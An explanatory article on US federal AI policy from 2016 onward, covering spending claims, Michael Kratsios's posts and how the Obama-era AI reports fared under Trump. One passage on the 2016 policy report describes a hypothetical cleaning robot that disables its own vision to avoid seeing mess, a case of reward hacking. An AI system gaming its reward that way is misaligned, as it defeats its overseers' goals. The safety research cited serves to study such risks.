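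Hwang and Clark had asked for this kind of direction a year earlier. It was also close to the views Kratsios had expressed at the summit. In its guidance, OMB had to look for ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties, privacy and national security.

The order brought no new money, and agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". Only Congress can appropriate funds, so a better criticism is that Trump set no spending target. Each agency was to budget whatever amount was "appropriate" for the priority, so it could comply while spending hardly any more than before.

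### How much was the government spending?

The administration's claims about AI spending are difficult to check. An OSTP report from the Obama years put federal spending on AI research at about $1 billion in 2015. Trump's officials told Metz that the figure for 2017 was $3 billion, but said the two weren't comparable because they didn't know how Obama's staff had done the calculation.

Three months later, the White House said in a fact sheet that unclassified research spending on "AI and related technologies" had grown by over 40 percent since 2015. A rise from $1 billion to $3 billion would be 200 percent, while 40 percent growth from $1 billion gives only $1.4 billion. Yet Kratsios said at the summit that the government had spent "billions" on unclassified AI research in 2017. If that means at least $2 billion, growth of about 40 percent implies a 2015 figure of at least $1.4 billion, well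 above the Obama administration's $1 billion. Officials had probably recounted the 2015 spending using a broader definition of AI, but the fact sheet doesn't include the definition or the amounts.

Obama also deserves credit for much of any growth up to 2017. Fiscal year 2017 began in October 2016, before the election, and the first budget Trump's staff prepared was for fiscal year 2018.

Kalil attacked that budget. The American Association for the Advancement of Science calculated that it would cut federal research funding by 15 percent, and Kalil told Metz that the administration was "headed in precisely the wrong direction". The White House described the same request as $151.2 billion for research and development, a 2 percent increase, so the two sides were evidently counting different things. Congress rejected most of the cuts, but the proposed cuts may still have done some harm. David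 Sutter, a retired Energy Department physicist, told Government Executive that any sensible program manager spends at the lower rate until Congress has decided. The 15 percent applied to research in general, and none of these figures shows a proposed cut in AI research specifically. Kratsios said Trump was requesting significant increases for AI research for fiscal year 2019.

Executive Order 13859 partly fixed the counting problem by requiring agencies to identify their AI programs every year and estimate the spending on each. But it defined artificial intelligence circularly, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI" followed by a list of examples, which left agencies a lot of room to decide what to include.

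### His later posts and his account of the first term

The Senate confirmed Kratsios as US CTO and associate director of OSTP on 1 August 2019 without opposition. In July 2020 he also became the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. Thomas (2020), in *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head*, called him an unusual choice, at 33 and with no background in defense. He was a managing director of Scale AI from 2021 to 2025. Trump then nominated him as OSTP director, and the Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 74 to 25, according to GovCIO Media's *Kratsios Brings AI, 5G, Future Tech to OSTP Forefront*. He also became an assistant to the president, a rank he did not have in 2017.

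Kratsios still held the post in November 2026. In a New York Times interview that October, he argued that science was slowing down and that companies should play a larger part in it. *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) disputed the interview.

Kratsios told Fox News in 2025 that Trump had signed the AI order "back in 2019 when people weren’t even talking about it". But people were already talking about AI. China had published its plan in 2017, and Intel's chief executive had asked for a national strategy at Kratsios's own summit. Kratsios also said the first Trump administration "got the ball rolling" on a national AI strategy, and the only step he cited was the 2019 order.

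Most of the achievements he listed for the Senate in 2025 also date from 2019 or later. These include regulatory principles for AI, a network of research institutes, a national AI office and the first AI guidelines agreed between governments. The main exception is the research budget priorities, which he began drafting in 2017.

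## Were the Obama AI reports dropped or continued?

The Trump administration continued some of the Obama AI reports more than others. It reissued the R&D plan in 2019 with most of the text unchanged. It also did some of what the broader policy report recommended, although it is often hard to tell whether officials were following the report or would have acted anyway. Its policies differed most from the report on automation and jobs. The administration shared the interest of Obama's advisers in training workers but opposed the stronger safety net they wanted.

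### What the three reports contained

The policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 12 October 2016 with a cover letter from Holdren and Smith. The National Science and Technology Council made 23 recommendations in it, ranging from opening government data to AI researchers to finishing a single policy on autonomous weapons. The report advised officials to check first whether existing rules covered a new risk. If new rules might slow useful inventions, officials were to look for ways to lower the cost without harming safety or fair competition. Kratsios made a similar argument at the 2018 summit, though he argued more strongly for waiting before regulating.

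The policy report treats safety mainly as an engineering problem. Much of the discussion comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a hypothetical cleaning robot as its example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for instance, might disable its own vision. The council wrote that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable, and it wanted AI developers to learn from aviation and bridge building. But it left that job to "AI professionals, safety professionals, and their professional societies" and gave no agency a role.

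The council agreed with most private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person at every cognitive task was at least decades away. It concluded that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on later ones. In case progress came faster, it asked the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI to keep a list of milestones and report on them to senior officials.

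The R&D plan, or in full the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), came out alongside the policy report. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, led the task force that wrote it. They set seven priorities, which they called strategies:

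1. long-term research
2. collaboration between people and AI
3. ethical, legal and societal implications
4. safety and security
5. shared data
6. standards and benchmarks
7. the research workforce

The task force also recommended a study of the workforce and a framework for coordinating the agencies' AI research. It was more specific about long-term safety than the policy report was. It called for research on systems that rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during testing and ways for them to learn what their users value.

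The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (the jobs report) followed on 20 December 2016, a month before Trump took office. Holdren and Smith signed it with the heads of Obama's three main economic and domestic policy councils. They cited estimates that automation threatened 9 to 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two, and expected low-paid workers to suffer most. For comparison, they noted that shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other employers add slightly more.

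The December jobs report recommended investing in AI, educating and training people for new jobs, and supporting workers who lost out. The support included stronger unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food assistance, as well as wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. The report has little on long-term AI, but its cover letter calls human-level AI "unlikely" within 20 years, whereas the October policy report had called it "very unlikely".

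### The R&D plan

Work on the R&D plan continued after its White House sponsors left. In 2017, Garris's *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* listed carrying out the plan's recommendations among the subcommittee's tasks. The task force had also suggested an AI working group for managers of agencies' research programs. The group did not exist in 2016 but had been formed by September 2018.

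In August 2018 the administration told the new Select Committee on AI to refresh the 2016 plan. Officials asked for public comments on 26 September in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018). They asked whether the plan needed revising, which aims to add, remove or change, and how agencies had carried it out or should carry it out. People had a month to reply in no more than ten pages.

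Some of the same people worked on both versions. Faisal D'Souza, technical coordinator of the 2016 task force, collected the comments. Parker, who had led that task force, joined OSTP in August 2018 to work on AI.

NITRD, the government's computing research program, published a list of 46 replies, including ones from IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, the American Medical Association and the privacy group EPIC. Jack Clark, who had complained in February that the country had no central AI strategy, replied for OpenAI.

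The Trump administration invited criticism of Obama's 2016 AI research plan and kept all seven of its strategies. In the cover letter to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), signed on 21 June 2019, Kratsios wrote that the first seven strategies "continue from the 2016 Plan" and that nobody had asked to remove any of them. Most of the replies came from companies, universities and professional societies with an interest in federal support for AI research, so this unanimity is not very impressive.

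The new eighth strategy was for the government to form more partnerships with companies, universities and allied countries. Many respondents had asked for closer work with industry, which was by then spending heavily on AI.

The 2019 update reprints the 2016 chapters with minor edits and puts new material in shaded boxes above them. Its editors also rewrote the one-paragraph summaries at the front. The differences in the ethics and safety strategies are as follows:

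| Passage | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics: summary | Research to understand AI's ethical, legal and social implications, and to design systems that "align with" society's goals | Research on systems that incorporate these concerns "through technical mechanisms" |
| Ethics: start of chapter | AI agents acting on their own should follow the norms people expect of each other | Same text, below a new box |
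| Ethics: fairness | Systems whose decisions people can interpret and examine for bias | Same text |
| Safety: summary | "Assurance is needed" before widespread use that systems will work safely, in a "well-understood manner" | "Advance knowledge of how to design" reliable, dependable, safe and trustworthy systems |
| Safety: start of chapter | Assurance of safe, secure and controlled operation before widespread use | Same text, below a new box |
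| Safety: long term | Research on self-monitoring, confinement, learning users' values, and values that survive self-modification | Same text |

The chapters on safety and ethics keep the older language, and new boxes add to it, although the summaries alone give the impression that the administration had weakened both strategies. The new safety summary omits the demand for assurance before widespread use, and the ethics summary is mostly about engineering. The ethics box calls for technical experts to work with specialists in law, philosophy and the social sciences. The safety box is blunter than anything in the 2016 chapter. It describes how attackers can fool an AI system, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it, and includes the acknowledgment that technical solutions "remain elusive". It also calls for methods of containing AI that "scale to match the capability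 and complexity of AI".

The update kept, word for word, the paragraph asking for long-term safety research on self-modifying software and on teaching machines human values, but keeping the text did not mean funding the research. None of the programs the update lists under safety is about either topic. They deal with self-driving vehicles, attacks on AI systems and military ethics.

The plan stayed in use after that. In November 2019, NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* grouped the agencies' AI research since 2016, the last year of Obama's presidency, under the plan's eight strategies. Under Joe Biden, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* again combined text from 2016 and 2019 with new material and added a ninth strategy on international collaboration. In April 2025, with Trump back in office and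 Kratsios running OSTP, the government asked for comments on another version.

### The policy report

The policy report had no such successor. The 2019 update is "by design" limited to research and makes no recommendations on regulation or on how the government should use AI. So what happened to the policy report can only be judged one recommendation at a time.

The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, which was responsible for carrying out several of the reports' recommendations, continued after both of its members from the CTO office left. In 2017 Garris was still co-chair, now with Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department. Garris's membership list matches the 2016 list except that it omits NASA. By 2019 the subcommittee had become the "operational and implementation arm" of the Select Committee, responsible for maintaining the R&D plan, and in 2023 it was still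 assigning work to the research managers' group. This is good evidence that Trump's staff didn't dismantle what Obama's staff had built. But the duties listed in 2019 don't include watching for milestones toward human-level AI, which was the subcommittee's most distinctive task in the policy report.

Other recommendations had mixed results:

- **Open data.** The policy report suggested an "Open Data for AI" initiative to release large numbers of government data sets. In February 2019 Trump's executive order on AI told agencies to review their data and models and make them easier for outside researchers to use. That is close to the original idea, though it came more than two years later.
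- **Self-driving vehicles.** The Transportation Department was to keep developing its framework for automated vehicles. It had already asked manufacturers in September 2016 to assess their own safety on 15 points. It issued new guidance in October 2018, and by May 2019 fourteen companies had published voluntary safety assessments.
- **Basic research.** Obama's staff wanted a steady increase in spending, which they put at $1.1 billion in 2015 and about $1.2 billion in 2016. DARPA announced a multiyear campaign called AI Next in September 2018. Whether total spending rose steadily is unclear, because the two administrations apparently counted it differently.
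- **Fair decisions about individuals.** Agencies that used AI to make important decisions about people were to test it for accuracy and fairness. Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in government in December 2020, after he had lost the election.
- **Autonomous weapons.** The government was to finish a single policy for all agencies. The Pentagon instead kept its own 2012 directive, which it updated in January 2023 and which covers only the Defense Department.

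The Transportation Department's work is the clearest case of continuity, but the White House probably had little to do with it. The department had its own staff, legal powers and reasons to deal with self-driving cars, so the departures from OSTP hardly affected it. It is also unclear what caused the continuity in open data and basic research. Kratsios's letter explicitly connects the old R&D plan to the new one, but for the policy report, most of the evidence is that Trump's officials later did things similar to what Obama's officials had recommended.

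### The jobs report

Mnuchin made his remark about the radar screen in March 2017, three months after the jobs report came out. He said AI was 50 to 100 years away from taking over American jobs, whereas the report's estimates covered the next decade or two. He later explained that he had been thinking of something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*. He accepted that robotics had already arrived, that self-driving cars were coming soon, and that workers needed to prepare.

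The clarification removes part of the disagreement, since Mnuchin's view of R2-D2 was similar to that of Obama's officials, who also thought human-level AI unlikely within 20 years. But their forecasts about jobs did not depend on human-level AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which announced the jobs report, named drivers and cashiers as workers likely to lose their jobs or see them change. Mnuchin had been talking about jobs too, so his original answer was poor even on his own later account.

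The Trump administration took several steps on worker training that Obama's advisers could have supported. Trump signed an order to expand apprenticeships in June 2017. In July 2018 he set up a National Council for the American Worker, and the White House asked companies to pledge training places. These measures were for workers in general, and Trump might well have taken them even if nobody had written about AI.

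Trump's first full budget request, in May 2017, proposed large cuts to Medicaid and food assistance, two programs that the jobs report had suggested strengthening. He effectively dropped this part of the report, but the choice had little to do with AI. Obama's advisers had written that most of their proposals would matter "regardless of AI-driven automation". The proposals were Democratic social policy with AI as an additional argument, and Trump, a Republican, had campaigned against much of it.

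### The missing web pages

Trump's White House replaced the whole of whitehouse.gov on inauguration day, including pages that had nothing to do with AI, and the National Archives kept a copy of Obama's site. The claim that the new administration deleted the reports is therefore misleading. The archived White House announcement of the jobs report has a banner describing the page as "frozen in time" and warning that some links may not work. Anyone who followed an old link in 2017 could easily have concluded that somebody had removed the reports on purpose.

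The documents also remained available elsewhere on government sites. The R&D plan was on NITRD's site, and the National Science Foundation notice of September 2018 gave its address. The National Archives has a copy of the jobs report from the Trump-era White House site, still marked with the press embargo for 20 December 2016, so the file seems to have stayed online during Trump's presidency. Critics could reasonably say that the new White House stopped promoting the reports, which is a weaker charge.

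### Did the reports prompt China's plan?

Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese AI policy at CNAS and had helped translate China's July 2017 plan, told Metz that the American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for it. The timing fits, since the Chinese plan came out nine months after the policy report. If Kania is right, China's leaders responded to the Obama administration's work sooner than the Trump administration did.

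The influence may have been smaller. Chinese ministries published a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, five months before the October reports. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, which drew enormous attention in China. The American reports may well have influenced the scale and content of the 2017 plan, but they can't have started the Chinese government's interest in AI.

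### The disputed "firsts"

Critics also accuse OSTP of later claiming "firsts" that ignored work done in 2016. The charge is weak against the two budget claims, which concern the 2017 memo and the fiscal year 2019 budget request. Both could be true even though Obama's staff had written a research plan, because a research plan is not a budget instruction.

It is also hard to reconcile with the 2019 update, in which the National Science and Technology Council called Obama's R&D plan the "first" and its work "prescient", and noted that other countries had since issued plans. The acknowledgment was a little grudging, because the update credited the 2016 plan to "the Federal Government" and its passage on AI as a priority of the administration starts in 2017. The critics have a better case against Kratsios's 2025 statement that the first Trump administration "got the ball rolling" on a national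 AI strategy, because he had signed the 2019 letter that traced seven of the eight research strategies to 2016.
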